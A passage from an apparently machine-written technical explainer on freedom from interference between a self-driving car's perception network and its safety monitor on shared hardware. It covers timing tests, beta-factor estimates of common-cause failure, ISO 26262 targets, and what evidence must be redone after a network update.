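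This kind of error is particularly bad for a safety test because the team most needs to find the slow runs. If the example car's team used a 12 ms pulse as a marker for a monitor that should take 4 ms, the test could misread the runs that missed the 10 ms deadline. A marker with a pattern the monitor can never produce, such as three short pulses in a row, would be safer than one recognized by its length.

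In the corrected tests, light memory load raised the average time on the cores only from 171 to 178 ms, and the slowest 1% of runs even looked slightly faster. But in one of the five tests, nearly every run took about 198 ms. Averaging all five tests obscured this slowdown. On the GPU, the average rose from 1.23 to 1.47 ms, and the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.8 ms.

The most serious problem appeared when another program wrote heavily to storage. In each of three tests on the GPU, the Jetson's log showed 100 completed runs. The external analyser recorded only the marker in the first test, about 60 runs in the second, and nothing in the third. Swami and Chougule do not know why. In the third test, the fault may have been in the computer that collected the analyser's data rather than in the Jetson. Three tests on one small computer are too few to show how often this happens.

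Still, the result matters for the example car because the microcontroller depends on a regular signal from the monitor. If that signal passed through a Linux driver, heavy storage traffic might block it, and the car would brake even though the monitor was working. The monitor's partition should therefore control the signal pin directly. The team should also record timing inside and outside the chip, and investigate every discrepancy between the two records before using either as evidence.

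### Can dependence be calculated?

Failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not simply the product of their separate probabilities, as the definitions in Ansys's guide explain. The usual way to put a number on this is IEC 61508's beta factor, the share of one channel's failures whose cause also disables the other. If a channel fails at rate λ, both fail together at about

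λ<sub>common</sub> = β × λ.

Engineers often estimate β by scoring a system's defences. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) scores control systems in nuclear power plants on eight factors, including separation, testing and safety culture. For one group of components, the estimated β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Nearly four-fifths of the software score came from two factors, separation and redundancy with diversity. This makes sense because identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes.

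Suppose a circuit that the monitor needs fails 100 times in a billion hours. With the hardware value of β, the common rate would be 4.5 in a billion hours, which is below ISO 26262's ASIL D target of 10 for random hardware failures. With the software value, it would be 43. The choice of β therefore determines whether the rate meets the target, and that choice is based on expert scores for a reactor's control system.

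The formula fits the network and the monitor even less well, because they are not copies of each other and there is no good reason to expect a fixed share of the network's failures to affect the monitor. In the earlier invented example, the network proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and multiplying this rate by 0.045 would mean that both programs fail together about once in 22,000 hours. But most of these paths would come from errors in how the network interprets images, and such errors cannot stop a monitor that uses lidar.

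The patent application on tracing circuits uses a different measure, the area of an initiator's cone of influence divided by the area of the whole circuit. A clock that reaches 30% of the circuit's area would score 0.3. The score is useful for deciding which initiators to examine first, but it measures how far a fault could spread, not how often faults occur.

ISO 26262 doesn't ask for a probability for design mistakes, as Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes. A single figure for the monitor's independence would therefore be misleading, because it would leave out the hypervisor defect, the compiler and the configuration tool, which are among the most worrying entries in the table. The team can calculate failure rates for shared hardware such as the regulator, but has to support the rest of the independence claim with reasoned argument.

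The argument is demanding. If the team applied the hardware target to all shared events, these could occur at most about once in 100 million hours. To show this by driving, with 95% confidence, the team would need 300 million hours without such an event, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night.

### After a network update

The carmaker may replace the network a month after finishing the analysis. Whether the evidence still holds depends on what the update changes and which limits the hardware enforces.

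| Evidence | New weights, same layers | Heavier model | New GPU driver or compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | Still valid | Check again if the model needs more memory | Check again if addresses change |
| Bound on the monitor's delay | Valid if hardware caps the traffic | Valid on the same condition, though the network may become too slow | Valid on the same condition |
| Voltage and heat tests | Probably valid; confirm with a short test | Repeat | Repeat |
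| GPU fault tests | Still valid | Repeat those with long jobs | Repeat |
| How often the network proposes a dangerous path | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again |

The last row is easy to forget because it doesn't concern interference. Suppose an update increases the frequency of dangerous paths from once in 1,000 hours to once in 100 hours. If the monitor is still out of action for one millionth of the time, the two failures coincide ten times as often, even though the monitor is as independent as before.

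A heavier model can invalidate some of the evidence even if every cap works. Suppose the team tested the cooling with the GPU drawing 35 W, and the new model makes it draw 40 W. The monitor's memory bound still holds, but the evidence for the power rail and throttling does not. If the team adds a fan or raises the voltage to compensate, it has changed the hardware and has to analyse that change too.

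Pop and Igna suggest linking each component in the safety model to its tests, so engineers can see which tests to repeat after a change. This saves time, provided the links include indirect effects. If the network were linked only to the GPU, an engineer who changed the network would not repeat the monitor's timing test on a hot chip. VDA (2025), from the German automotive industry association, also has a chapter on risk analysis along the integration chain, and its worked examples include an event tree for an over-the-air update. An event tree follows one starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard. For the example car, the tree should include an update that installs the new network but leaves the old firewall rules in place.

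A carmaker that plans frequent updates should set limits for the network before it does the original analysis. These could include 290 MB/s of memory traffic, 35 W of GPU power, a fixed area of memory and a maximum message size. The team then tests the monitor with everything at its limit instead of with the current network. The same evidence of freedom from interference then covers any later network that stays within the limits, as long as hardware or rated software enforces them. Limits that nothing enforces, such as how fast the GPU's current may rise, still need a new measurement for every release.
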